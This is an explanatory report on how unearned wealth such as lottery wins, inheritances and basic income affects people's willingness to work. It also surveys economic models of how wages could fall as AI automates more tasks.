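Lotteries can show how wealth affects work, because only chance decides who wins among people who hold the same number of tickets in the same draw. If the winners then work less than the others, the money is the reason. Their hourly wages and tax rates on earnings stay roughly the same, so the change in work is close to a pure income effect. Comparing rich people with poor people shows little about this effect, because many rich people became rich by working hard.

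Comparing lottery winners with non-winners can mislead if researchers don't know how many tickets each person bought, since people who buy many tickets win more often and may also have different attitudes to work. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) uses unusually good records from three Swedish lotteries. For one of these, a monthly subscription lottery, it matches each big winner with up to 100 players of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets and did not win.

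Lottery players may also differ from the general population. In two of the three Swedish lotteries, players had less education than other Swedes of their age and sex, though similar incomes. American winners earn about as much as other taxpayers but are more often male and single. But a little over half of Americans say they play a lottery each year.

Most lottery winners don't seem to waste the money. One Swedish lottery pays some winners a lump sum and others a monthly income for 10 to 50 years, and both groups reduced their earnings by similar amounts.

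### Winners in American tax records

Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records from 1999 to 2016 to follow 90,731 people of working age who had won at least $30,000 in a lottery. In an event study, they compared the change in winners' earnings from before the win to after it with the change over the same years among people who won later. The two groups' earnings moved together until the first group won. In the following year, the winners' wages fell by about $3,600, or 10%, and stayed down.

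For every $100 won after tax, households earned about $2.30 less each year. To compare this with a basic income, the researchers converted each prize into a yearly income by spreading it, with 2.5% interest, over the winner's remaining years up to age 80. For the average winner, $100 comes to about $4.50 a year. Households therefore earned about 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, a marginal propensity to earn of about minus 0.52.

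Winners with higher incomes cut their earnings more for each extra dollar of unearned income. The reduction was 67 cents in the highest-income quarter and 31 cents in the lowest, close to the 28 cents in OpenResearch's trial with low-income households. But people on low incomes were more likely to stop working altogether. A $100,000 prize lowered the share with a job by 5.2 percentage points in the lowest quarter and 2.3 points in the highest. This may be because well-paid people find it easier to work less without quitting. A consultant can turn down projects, for example, while a warehouse worker may be offered only full shifts.

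Quitting accounted for about half of the fall in winners' own wages. An extra $10,000 a year in unearned income also made winners about two percentage points more likely to move to an employer with lower average pay, and about two points less likely to move to one with higher pay. They were probably giving up some pay for a more pleasant job. Income from self-employment fell too, so few winners seem to have used the money to build a business.

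#### What this implies for a basic income

In a 2021 version of the paper, Golosov and colleagues used these results to estimate that each dollar of UBI would reduce earnings by at least 52 cents. A payment of $12,000 a year to every household would cut average household earnings, then about $50,000, by more than $6,000. Funding it would take an extra tax of about 27% on earnings, including 2.5 percentage points to replace revenue lost because people earned less.

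The 52-cent estimate leaves out any discouraging effect of the tax itself. If people earn 3% less when their take-home pay per hour falls by 10%, each dollar of UBI reduces earnings by about a dollar. But the reduction is at least 52 cents only if people never respond to lower take-home pay by working more. The long-run history of working hours that Boppart and Krusell studied suggests that they do, slightly, which could bring the total below 52 cents.

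### Why Swedish winners seem to respond less

Cesarini and colleagues found that winning one million kronor, about $140,000, in a Swedish lottery reduced winners' yearly earnings by 5.5%. It also shortened their working week by 1.3 hours and lowered the share of winners in work by two percentage points. The effect began almost immediately and lasted more than ten years.

The researchers then used a model to extend these results over a whole working life. They estimated the lifetime marginal propensity to earn, which is how much a winner's after-tax earnings change over the rest of their life for each dollar won. It is minus 17 cents for someone who wins at 20 and minus 4 cents for someone who wins at 60. Winners of all ages cut their yearly earnings by similar amounts, but a 60-year-old has only about five working years left, so the smaller total doesn't show that older people are more attached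 to their jobs.

The American 52 cents and the Swedish figures measure different things. Golosov and colleagues recalculated the Swedish results, for someone who wins at 30, to match their own:

| Change in earnings per extra dollar of unearned income | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Household earnings before tax | −0.52 | −0.33 |
| Winner's own earnings before tax | −0.43 | −0.27 |
| Winner's own earnings after tax | −0.41 | −0.14 |

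The after-tax row uses a slightly lower interest rate, which makes little difference. A winner's spouse often works less too, so counting only the winner misses part of the reduction in work. The choice between earnings before and after tax matters more in Sweden, where taxes are high and a worker who gives up 100 kronor of pay has much less than 100 kronor less to spend.

Measured by household earnings before tax, which is the best comparison, Swedish winners still respond about 40% less than American winners. Dutch winners behave much like Swedish ones. Health insurance can't explain the gap, because many Americans get theirs through an employer, which gives them an extra reason to keep a job. A more plausible explanation is that Europeans already have more time off. Swedish law gives full-time workers five weeks of holiday, so the extra time off a prize can buy may be worth less to them.

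Differences in method also explain why an earlier American study found a much smaller drop in earnings. In 2001 Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote reported that Massachusetts lottery winners earned 11 cents less per dollar of unearned income. They counted prizes before tax and assumed an interest rate of 10%, which makes a prize count as a much larger yearly income. With the same assumptions, Golosov and colleagues find a drop of 13 cents in their own data.

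### Most winners keep working

Surveys of lottery winners seem to contradict the tax records. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, found that 100 of 117 winners in Ohio and Iowa (85%) were still working. They cite a 1985 survey by the sociologist H. Roy Kaplan in which 11% of winners quit. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review, conclude that the vast majority of winners choose to keep working, and take this as a sign that work has value beyond money.

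The survey and tax evidence mostly fit together. The median American prize in the tax records was about $44,000 per adult after tax, or $1,900 a year, which is too little to retire on. The average prize was $181,000. Employment fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points per $100,000 across all incomes, so a prize of that size would lead about one worker in twelve to quit. The other eleven would still have jobs, but many would work less. A nurse who cuts her week from five days to three counts in a survey as still working, while her tax return shows a 40% fall in pay.

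Many lottery winners haven't won enough to stop working, so the fact that most keep working is weak evidence that people value work for its own sake. The Ohio and Iowa survey is more informative because its average prize was $3.63 million before tax, but only 16% of the winners who received the questionnaire returned it. Arvey and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have been more conscientious than the rest, and conscientious people are probably also more likely to keep a job.

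Surveys of million-dollar lottery winners have found very different rates of quitting work. Nearly 80% quit in Kaplan's 1978 study, but only about one in four did in a larger survey he published in 1987. Inflation may explain part of the difference, since a million dollars bought much more in the 1970s, but small samples and missing answers probably matter too. Tax records avoid the problem of missing answers.

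When Gallup asked American workers in August 2013 to imagine winning $10 million, two-thirds said they would go on working and 31% said they would stop. In three polls before the 2008–2009 recession, 39% to 44% had said they would stop. Answers that change this much with the economy may be a poor guide to how people would respond to a permanent change in wealth.

### The largest prizes

The largest prizes reduce earnings least per dollar won. In the American records, annual earnings fell by more than $5.50 for each $100 won among winners of less than $300,000, and by less than $1 among winners of more than $1 million. The drop per dollar can be small even when a big winner stops working, because they can't lose more than their whole pay. Someone who earns $35,000, wins $5 million and quits loses only 70 cents a year in earnings for each $100 won.

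The figure for smaller prizes is harder to explain. Someone who wins $50,000 would earn about $2,750 less a year, but the prize would provide only about $2,200 a year if spread over their life, leaving them poorer than before they won. Many of these winners probably spend the money within a few years and take time off while it lasts, like recipients in a pilot. If so, the 52 cents may overstate the response to a permanent income. Golosov and colleagues believe that winners spread the money over their lives, because winners' investment income after a win fits that pattern on average. But people with small prizes could spend quickly without changing the average much, since the big winners hold much of the money.

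In the Ohio and Iowa survey, lottery winners who kept working had received $2.59 million on average, which implies an average of nearly $10 million for the 17 who stopped. A few huge jackpots could account for much of that difference.

Winners who told the survey that work was important in their lives were less likely to quit, and the difference was greatest among those with the largest prizes. Those who were satisfied with their jobs were also less likely to quit. The reservation transfer roughly predicts this, since the value of the job itself can determine whether people stay only when they can afford to leave. One respondent, a 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million, called the money "just a bonus" that would not affect his work habits. But some winners answered these questions as long as 12 years after winning, and those who had kept their jobs may have come to value work more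 because they stayed.

### Heirs

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie argued in 1891 that parents who leave great wealth to their sons deaden the sons' talents and energy. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen tested this in *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993), using American tax records from before and after people inherited. A single person who inherited about $150,000, roughly half a million in today's money, was about four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who inherited less than $25,000. This supports Carnegie's view that inherited wealth discourages work, but most people with the larger inheritances may still have kept working if few of those with small inheritances stopped.

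Newer studies from the Nordic countries, which have detailed population registers, also find that inheritance affects work. In Sweden, Mikael Elinder, Oscar Erixson and Henry Ohlsson found in 2012 that people who inherited more later earned less. A Norwegian study from 2019, *Heterogeneity of the Carnegie Effect*, found that the response varies with the size of the inheritance and the heir's age. According to *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026), which summarises inheritance research, women work about 1.5 hours a week less after inheriting, while men hardly change their hours. Daughters may also spend more time caring for a surviving parent, so the money may not explain all of this difference.

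Inheritances are a less reliable test than lotteries because heirs often know the money is coming. A woman who expects her parents' house may choose a less demanding career at 30 and change nothing when she inherits at 58. A study that compares her earnings just before and after the inheritance would show no effect. Inheritance studies may understate how much family wealth affects work, especially for people who grew up expecting it, as children would in a society that lived on capital income.

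### Early retirement

Wealth has a clearer effect near the usual age of retirement. Among American lottery winners aged 62 to 64, about 43% would have left the labour force even without a prize. Each $100,000 won raised that share by about five percentage points. The money hardly changed the share who claimed a public pension, so many of those who left early were probably living on the prize. In Sweden, a prize had no clear effect on retirement, perhaps because the pension system steers most people to stop working at 65.

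Other researchers have studied whether people retire early when share or house prices rise, and their results differ even in the direction of the effect. The effect is hard to measure partly because a stock market boom often comes with a strong job market, which gives people a reason to keep working.

Some people save much of their pay for years so they can stop work decades before the usual age. A common target is 25 times a year's spending, or $1 million for someone who lives on $40,000 a year. These savers show that people in their forties can leave paid work by choice, but they don't show how many would, because they wanted to leave badly enough to save for it. A colleague who liked the job and spent the salary would probably behave differently with the same $1 million.

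### How much wealth would make most people quit?

If each additional $100,000 kept lowering the share of people with a job by 3.7 percentage points, however large the prize, half of the workers would quit at about $1.1 million per adult after tax, or roughly $1.5 million in today's prices. Spread over the winner's life, that prize would pay about 140% of what the average winner earned before. This estimate is at least plausible because it falls between the two results in the earlier worked example, where the person quit at 87% of their pay if only full-time work was available and at 167% if they could choose their hours.

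The estimate could still be badly wrong, because it applies one average to prizes of very different sizes. The Ohio and Iowa survey suggests that it takes far more money to make people quit, and Kaplan's 1978 study suggests that a million dollars was enough at the time. On this evidence, most workers would probably need a secure income well above their current pay before they left for good.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how many workers would quit if they received the payments discussed earlier. A permanent income at the poverty line, $16,000 a year, is worth about as much as a $360,000 prize and would lead about one worker in eight to quit. In the hypothetical economy where output doubled and each adult received an equal share of capital income, $52,000, about four in ten would quit.

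Those figures may not hold if everyone became rich. A winner who quits today has free afternoons while their friends are at work. If four in ten neighbours had also quit, the winner would have company, and the norm of working would weaken, which would probably lead more people to quit. But everyone could now bid for a house by the sea, so prices would rise and some people would keep working to afford one.

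Wages could also rise if employers still needed the people who quit. Lottery winners, like recipients in basic income pilots, can usually find another job if they regret leaving, so their choices are much weaker evidence about people no one will hire.

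## Would people go on working for the love of it?

Most lottery winners keep their jobs, but most have not won enough to leave them, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how many people work for love. Julian Jacobs asked people directly in a survey of 8,234 working-age adults, about 2,000 each in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The polling organisation More in Common ran the survey in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works.

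### What people want from a job

Respondents with jobs rated how much pay, a sense of purpose, companionship, recognition and other aspects of work mattered to them. Jacobs averaged the ratings into four scores and grouped people by their highest score. A third of the people he could classify are intrinsically motivated, meaning they care most about purpose, learning or contributing to society. Another 26% care most about pay and benefits, 23% about community at work, and 17% about status.

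These motives hardly vary with income or occupation. Intrinsic motivation comes first for 32% of people in the poorest third of households and 34% in the richest, and for 33% of craft workers and 38% of professionals. Countries differ more, with pay coming first for 38% of Americans but only 19% of Danes, who have a much stronger safety net.

The pay group is probably too small. About a third of the classified workers gave their highest score to two or three motives, and Jacobs broke each tie in favour of the motive that fewer people rate so highly. A nurse who gave full marks to both pay and purpose therefore counts as intrinsically motivated. Jacobs also left out 882 workers who rated all four motives equally or rated none as important. The groups may also partly reflect people's jobs, since someone whose job offers only pay may well say that pay matters most.

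### What it would take to make them quit

Jacobs then asked what guaranteed income would persuade each worker to quit. Offers started at 60% of their current salary, with benefits such as health cover and pension preserved, and rose in steps of ten percentage points to 120%. Just over half would have quit for 80% of their salary or less, and about three-quarters for 100% or less. 20% would have stayed even at 120%.

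| What matters most | Median demand, without those who refused every offer | Median demand, with them | Refused every offer | Would volunteer or care for someone | Would seek paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic value | 80% of salary | 90% | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Pay | 70% | 80% | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| Community | 70% | 80% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status | 60% | 70% | 17% | 45% | 55% |

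People who love their jobs want more money to leave them, but for most the difference is small. After adjusting for income, age, occupation and country, Jacobs estimates that intrinsically motivated workers want 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points more of their salary to quit than those who work mainly for pay. On a salary of $60,000, that is about $2,800 to $3,500 a year.

Expected pay rises may explain why some people refused every offer, but they are unlikely to explain most refusals, because workers under 30, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, asked for the least. But the 20% figure depends partly on India, where 29% refused every offer, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three countries. More in Common surveyed Indians online, and 77% of the Indian sample had a degree, so the sample does not represent the country's workforce well.

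The offer also differs from a UBI because respondents would get the money only if they quit, whereas a UBI would be paid either way. A worker who earns $40,000 and turns down the survey's offer of $32,000 is $8,000 better off for staying, but with a UBI of $32,000 they would be $40,000 better off for staying. The person in the earlier worked example would need 46% of their pay to leave a full-time job if the money depended on leaving, and 87% if it came as a UBI. The survey therefore probably overstates how many people would quit if they received a UBI of the same size. But it can't show how many would quit for less than 60% of their salary, because it never offered less.

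Status-driven workers ask for the least, which seems odd for people who care about their standing. Jacobs suggests that they see a guaranteed income as a financial cushion while they look for a more prestigious job or start a business. This explains only part of the difference, since 49% of them would seek paid work or start a business, compared with 47% of the intrinsic and community groups, after adjusting for age, income and other factors. They are also the most confident of finding a comparable job elsewhere, and seem less attached to the one they have.

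In every group, workers who thought AI was likely to replace them would accept less money to quit. Someone who expects to lose a job next year gives up little by taking money to leave now. If this is the reason, some of the exits that look voluntary in the survey are early responses to expected job loss, though Jacobs notes that pessimism could explain both the expectation of being replaced and the willingness to accept less.

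### What they say they would do next

In a separate question, people imagined being made redundant and receiving a basic income. Of those who work mainly for pay, 79% chose rest, hobbies or travel, and only 11% would look for another full-time job. Volunteering or care appealed to 57% of intrinsically motivated workers, while 55% of status-driven workers would seek paid work or start a business.

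Jacobs concludes that people who work for the money would in effect retire. That is too strong, because respondents could choose several activities, and 46% of this group would also volunteer or care for someone, while 39% would seek paid work or start a business. They differ from intrinsically motivated workers by 11 percentage points on volunteering and care, so the two groups are more alike than the headline figures suggest. The volunteering and care category also combines looking after one's own mother with helping strangers.

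All these answers are intentions that nobody in the survey had to act on. People who received money in OpenResearch's trial mostly used the time they gained for leisure, though few gave up work entirely. People with more free time than they had might behave differently.

### Answers to the lottery question

Researchers have long asked Americans whether they would go on working if they won the lottery. *How many Americans would keep working after winning the lottery?*, a 2011 blog post, reports that about 80% said yes in 1955. The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers* gives the share as 73% between 1980 and 1993 and 68% between 1994 and 2006. Scott Highhouse, a psychologist who studied the trend, told the newspaper that nobody knows why it fell. People may have become more honest about wanting to stop, or less inclined to see work as a religious duty.

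These figures seem to conflict with the three-quarters who would quit in Jacobs's survey. One reason is that lottery winners, like UBI recipients, keep the money whether or not they work. Another is that people can go on working without staying in the same job. In CareerBuilder's survey of 3,372 American workers, *Half of U.S. Workers Would Keep Working if They Won the Lottery* (2014), 51% would still work after a win but only 30% would keep their current job. That 30% is fairly close to the quarter of Jacobs's respondents who would refuse their full salary.

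Age also affects the answers. In Gallup's 2013 poll, older workers were much more likely than young ones to say they would stop working, while young workers were more willing to change employers. Jacobs finds that young workers would leave their current job for a smaller payment than older ones. Both results make sense if many young people want to leave their particular job, while many older people want to stop working altogether.

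People who say they would keep working after a lottery win do not necessarily love their work. In *Most Employees Would Continue Working after Winning Lottery, finds CareerBuilder*, the most common reason they gave was that they would be bored without work (77%), followed by a sense of purpose and accomplishment (76%), while 23% said they would miss their colleagues. Someone who fears boredom might be happy to leave if they found something better to do.

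Enthusiasm for the job matters. Gallup's *"Engaged" Workers Would Keep Jobs Upon Winning Lottery* reports that nearly two-thirds of workers who are enthusiastic about their work and workplace say they would keep their current job after winning $10 million, compared with under half of other workers. The question is hypothetical, and a British version produced different results. In a survey of 1,000 workers by the software company Employment Hero, 40% said they would go on working and 43% said they would not.

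### What artists do with a basic income

Artists are a good test of whether people work for love, because many already do badly paid work they care about and support it with other jobs. From August 2022 to February 2026, Ireland paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week. The government chose them at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants and paid about 1,000 others a small sum to act as a comparison group (Baker, 2026, *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts*).

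After a year, artists who received a basic income spent eight more hours a week on their art than the comparison group, according to the Irish government. After two years the difference was 11 hours, and recipients spent less time on work outside the arts, *Basic Income for the Arts* reports. They were no more likely to do unpaid work in the arts, so the extra time seems to have gone into their own practice rather than free work for others.

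The earnings of people on Ireland's basic income for the arts did not fall. Recipients earned over €500 a month more from the arts than the comparison group and about €280 less from other work, according to the Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*. The gain may be smaller, because yearly totals in the same press release work out at about €300 a month more from the arts and €270 less from other work for each recipient. In the first year, recipients also put €550 a month more into their practice than the comparison group, so much of the extra income may have gone on costs.

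The trial is unusually reliable. Sanders and Piggott (2026), in *What happens when you give artists free money?*, note that participants received hundreds of euros for completing surveys, and very few dropped out. But the trial included only people who already worked in the arts, so it can't show whether people in other jobs would take up art. The paper adds that a permanent scheme might draw more people into the arts, and they might respond differently.

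Most of the benefit went to the artists. The consultancy Alma Economics estimated the gain in their wellbeing at almost €80 million over three years, and the value of the extra art to audiences at €16.9 million. The payments cost the government just under €72 million after accounting for extra tax revenue and welfare savings. Wellbeing is hard to price, but these figures suggest that people who work for love may gain more themselves than they produce for others.

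In October 2025 the government said it would make the scheme permanent, although it would still pay each artist for only three years before moving on to a different 2,000. More than 10,000 people applied, but by early December 2026 the government had selected only 1,247, according to Baker. The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026) attributes part of the delay to appeals by rejected applicants. The government has set aside €34.4 million for a full year of payments, according to Casey's *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027* (2026). Since each artist's payments will end, even the permanent scheme can't show what people would do with a lifelong income.

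#### More art for less money in New York

The economist David Throsby proposed in 1994 that artists take other jobs mainly to pay for time to make art. Suppose a painter works 40 hours a week, earns $10 an hour from painting and $25 an hour in a bar, and needs $700 a week to live. She has to spend 20 hours in the bar. If she receives $1,000 a month, or about $230 a week, she needs to earn only $470, so she can cut her bar work to about five hours and paint for 35. She still works 40 hours a week but earns about $230 less.

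Noonan and Woronkowicz (2026) tested this idea in *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model*, using a programme that paid 2,400 New York artists $1,000 a month for 18 months. Recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on arts work than similar applicants who did not get the money, and 2.4 fewer hours on other work. They worked slightly more in total but earned less from both kinds of work. Ordinary theory predicts that unearned income reduces hours, so the result supports Throsby's idea, although the shift was much smaller than in the painter's case. Disadvantaged artists were more likely to be selected, and the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched recipients with artists who were otherwise alike.

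Extra time on art brought in more money in Ireland but not in New York. So a basic income could either help artists build a career or let them do more work that few people will pay for.

### Programmers and volunteers

Open-source software, which anyone may use and change without charge, is an example of valuable work that people do out of interest. In the early 2000s, the management researchers Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf surveyed 684 programmers who worked on such projects. Their strongest motive was the enjoyment of feeling creative, but about 40% were paid for the work. Today most changes to Linux, the best-known open-source project, come from people who make them as part of their jobs.

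Open source is weaker evidence for life after wages than it seems, because many unpaid contributors live on a salary from another job and use skills they learned there. A basic income would let some of them work on their projects full-time, but it is less clear who would do the tedious work, such as fixing old security flaws at short notice, if companies stopped paying for it.

Volunteering is far more common but takes up little time. About 28% of Americans volunteered through an organisation in the year to September 2023, according to the federal agency AmeriCorps. They worked nearly five billion hours in total, or about an hour and a quarter a week each, so a society that relied on volunteers would need them to do much more than they do now.

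Free time alone doesn't seem to make people volunteer. In a 2015 survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 27% of employed people had volunteered in the past year, compared with 23% of unemployed people and 21% of those outside the labour force. Part-time workers volunteered most, at 31%. People without jobs are more often ill, short of money or very old, which may explain the gap. Colleagues also ask each other to help, so people who leave work might be asked less often. The figures are more encouraging for a society in which people work shorter weeks than for one in which most have stopped working.

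### Would the passion last?

The hopeful view is that people already want to make things, teach and care for others, but earning a living leaves them too little time. The artists' behaviour supports this view, since they used the money to do more of their chosen work. So does the large share of Jacobs's respondents who said they would volunteer or care for someone. A basic income could also free people to follow unpaid vocations, such as looking after a disabled brother full-time.

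But most people may have no such vocation. Artists are unusual in having chosen a life of low pay for the sake of their work, whereas OpenResearch's recipients mostly chose leisure. Someone who has worked shifts since 18 may never have had the chance to find out what they enjoy, so a three-year trial might miss interests that take longer to develop. The evidence so far gives this hope little support.

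Many crafts also need customers or institutions. A novelist can write alone, but a surgeon needs a hospital and patients, and an orchestral violinist needs an orchestra. In Ireland, only 31% of basic income recipients could live on their arts work alone, compared with 22% of the comparison group, according to the broadcaster RTÉ. An unpaid violinist could still join an amateur orchestra, though she might find it a poor substitute for a professional one.

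Chess suggests that people can stay passionate about an activity even when machines do it better. Computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and many millions of people still play. But the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost a match to a Google DeepMind program in 2016, retired three years later and gave unbeatable AI as a reason. Being surpassed by machines may discourage champions more than amateurs, who can enjoy a game without being the best.

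AI is most likely to weaken the motivation of people who work because they enjoy being useful. A programmer who likes puzzles can go on solving them after AI learns to do it faster, but one who fixes bugs because thousands of people depend on the software has less reason to continue if AI can fix them in a minute. Jacobs's intrinsic group includes people who care most about contributing to society, so some of the workers who seem most attached to their jobs could lose what they value when a machine takes over, even if they can still do the same tasks. Care work is probably safer, because a lonely patient may want a person's company.

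### Does unpaid passion count as work?

Labour statistics don't count unpaid work done for the love of it as employment. Agencies generally count people as employed if they did at least an hour's work for pay or profit in the week of the survey. An Irish painter who is trying to sell her pictures is in the labour force even if she sells nothing that month, but someone who spends 30 hours a week maintaining free software without pay is not.

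Under these rules, the participation rate could be a poor guide to how people live in a post-work society. If most adults lived on dividends and sold a few pots or piano lessons, participation would stay high even though hardly anyone needed a wage. If they gave the pots and lessons away instead, participation would collapse, though they might spend their days in much the same way.

Someone who quits a job to work unpaid counts as leaving paid work, however hard they work. If a teacher earning $40,000 a year resigns and runs free classes, her pupils still learn, but the government loses the tax on her salary.

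## Would there still be wages to earn if machines could do almost every job?

A piano teacher can keep teaching for pay only if pupils would choose her over a machine. AI has become a serious rival for work done at a computer in about a year. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation, with an average of about 25 hours of professional work each. An agent completes a project only if its work is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the next-best score in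 the table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

There are still many jobs that machines can't do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores on the index would not mean AI could take over whole digital professions, because its projects are well defined and self-contained. An architect, for example, also has to notice when the client has asked for the wrong building. The index leaves out physical work too. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a robotics test, up from 27.6% for the previous version, but the test was simulated. Still, scores on the index rose sixteenfold in 13 months, so it is reasonable to ask what people could earn if the trend continued.

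### Comparative advantage

One argument that paid work would survive comes from the theory of trade. Even if machines were better than people at everything, they could not do everything at once as long as computing power was scarce. People would have a comparative advantage in the tasks where using a machine meant giving up the most other output.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce either 100 reports or 20 meals, and a person either one report or 10 meals. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up five reports for each meal it makes, while the person gives up a tenth of a report, so the person should cook. An hour of human cooking saves half an hour of machine time, which can produce 50 more reports. If machine time rents for $40 an hour, the person's work is worth $20 an hour to an employer.

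This argument shows that people would have work, but not that they could live on the pay. If computing power became so plentiful that machine time rented for $2 an hour, the cook's wage would fall from $20 an hour to $1. Leaving aside ingredients, the price of a meal would fall from $2 to 10 cents, so an hour's pay would still buy ten meals. But land would not become cheaper. If the cook's room cost $30 a day, the $160 earned in an eight-hour day used to cover it, but the new daily pay of $8 would not.

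Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant once its wage falls below the cost of keeping a person alive. They expect this to happen if machines become ever better than people at turning energy and raw materials into goods. Trade theory leaves out this possibility because it takes a country's workers as given and covers only how best to use them. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses, whose role tractors first reduced and then eliminated.

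Korinek and Juelfs also calculate how soon workers could become redundant if the cost of replacing one halved every two years, roughly as the cost of computing has. A machine that did a person's job for $1 million a year would cost less than the $16,000 poverty guideline after about 12 years. Even one that cost $1 billion would cost less than $1,000 after about 40 years.

### Wages in an economy of computing power

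Restrepo builds a theory of the whole economy from the idea of replacement cost. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Food, energy, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts and literature are probably supplementary, because people would value more of them but the economy could grow without more of them.

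He concludes that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If people did all the cooking in the example, the number of reports would grow with computing power while the number of meals stayed the same. At some point another meal would be worth more than another five reports, and the machines would start to cook as well. From then on, a cook is useful only because each meal saves some machine time. In the simplest version of the model, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is:

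Y = A × (Q + H)

A worker's wage equals the output of the computing power needed to replace them. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power it would take to replicate everyone's work. This share tends to zero as Q grows, because H depends on the number of people and their skills, not on Q.

Labour's share could take a while to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and eight-million-fold to match eight billion brains, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. But software may need far less computing to do people's jobs than their brains use, in which case labour's share would fall sooner.

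Pay for supplementary work stays low in this theory because people keep these jobs only while they do them for less than the computing would cost. If a potter's pay rose above that cost, it would become worthwhile to automate the pottery. People could keep familiar jobs for a long time, but their wages would not rise with the economy.

If computing power limits the pace of automation, Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually as people move out of automated tasks. If AI research is the limit, a breakthrough can cut pay suddenly by enabling AI to do the last task that kept a skill scarce. A translator, for example, might earn good rates for difficult legal contracts right up until AI can translate them.

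Restrepo finds that total wages would not fall below what they were before AI could do all work, because people could always form a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to bid for them against a much richer economy outside. Restrepo points out that wages and income from land would together still be higher than before, but this would do little for workers who own no land.

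One reply, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), adds physical tasks that need a very large amount of computing power to automate. Moravec's paradox is that some things people find easy, like walking over rough ground, take machines an enormous amount of computation. The need for so much computation protects human work by itself only if computing power stops growing. If computing power grows without limit, human work stays protected only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate.

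### How wages could collapse before full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a gloomier forecast. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, output depends on many different tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Machines can do a share Φ of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. With the values the paper uses for its simulations, the wage is:

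wage = 0.5 × (1 − Φ)² / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)²

K is the amount of machinery per worker. The economy starts with 61% of tasks automated and K at 4.6. The table shows how the wage changes, as a percentage of its starting level, if automation advances while K stays the same or more than doubles.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with K at 4.6 | Wage with K at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100% | 151% |
| 70% | 83% | 166% |
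| 80% | 44% | 132% |
| 90% | 36% | 43% |
| 100% | 36% | 36% |

With the original machinery, the wage reaches its lowest level when only 82% of tasks are automated. By then, workers have crowded into so few tasks that they are no longer scarcer in those tasks than machines are in the rest. Any further workers have to do tasks that machines can also do, and earn no more than the machines. The formula stops applying at that point, and the wage stays at 36% of its starting level. Output has risen by about 31% by then.

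More machinery postpones the collapse, because people become scarce relative to machines again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and investment. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year in their simulations, investment keeps up and wages rise with output, at about 2% a year. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If AI suddenly automates a large share of tasks but some difficult ones remain, wages collapse, then recover from about the ninth year, once businesses have built enough machinery to make labour scarce again.

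Workers could therefore lose most of their pay years before machines could do everything. Some might later get it back, but all of them would need another income in the meantime.

The outlook for wages is worse if production also depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. In one simulation where such a resource earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and workers are no longer scarce after 25, even though automation is slow. AI that speeds up research can instead make wages rise again after a collapse, because it makes both machines and people more productive.

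The two models start from different economies, which is why these results seem to contradict Restrepo's finding that total wages don't fall below their earlier level. Restrepo compares a world with AI to one with no computing power. Korinek and Suh's workers already use a lot of machinery, which makes their labour valuable, and the 36% they end up with is what they would earn without machines. Today's workers are much closer to Korinek and Suh's, so Restrepo's result gives them little reason to expect that their wages won't fall.

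### Would people pay more for a human?

In both models, buyers care about what they get, not who made it. Korinek and Juelfs call jobs nostalgic if people would keep them because customers want a human, even if a machine could do the work better or more cheaply. They mention priests, judges and lawmakers, and the same might be true of carers, athletes and potters. These jobs need customers who can tell a person's work from a machine's, still prefer a person, and have enough money to pay one.

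A nostalgic job lasts only if the worker will do it for no more than the machine's price plus the human premium, which is the extra amount a customer would pay to have a person do it. If a machine-made bowl costs $5 and a buyer would pay $20 more for a handmade one, a potter can charge up to $25.

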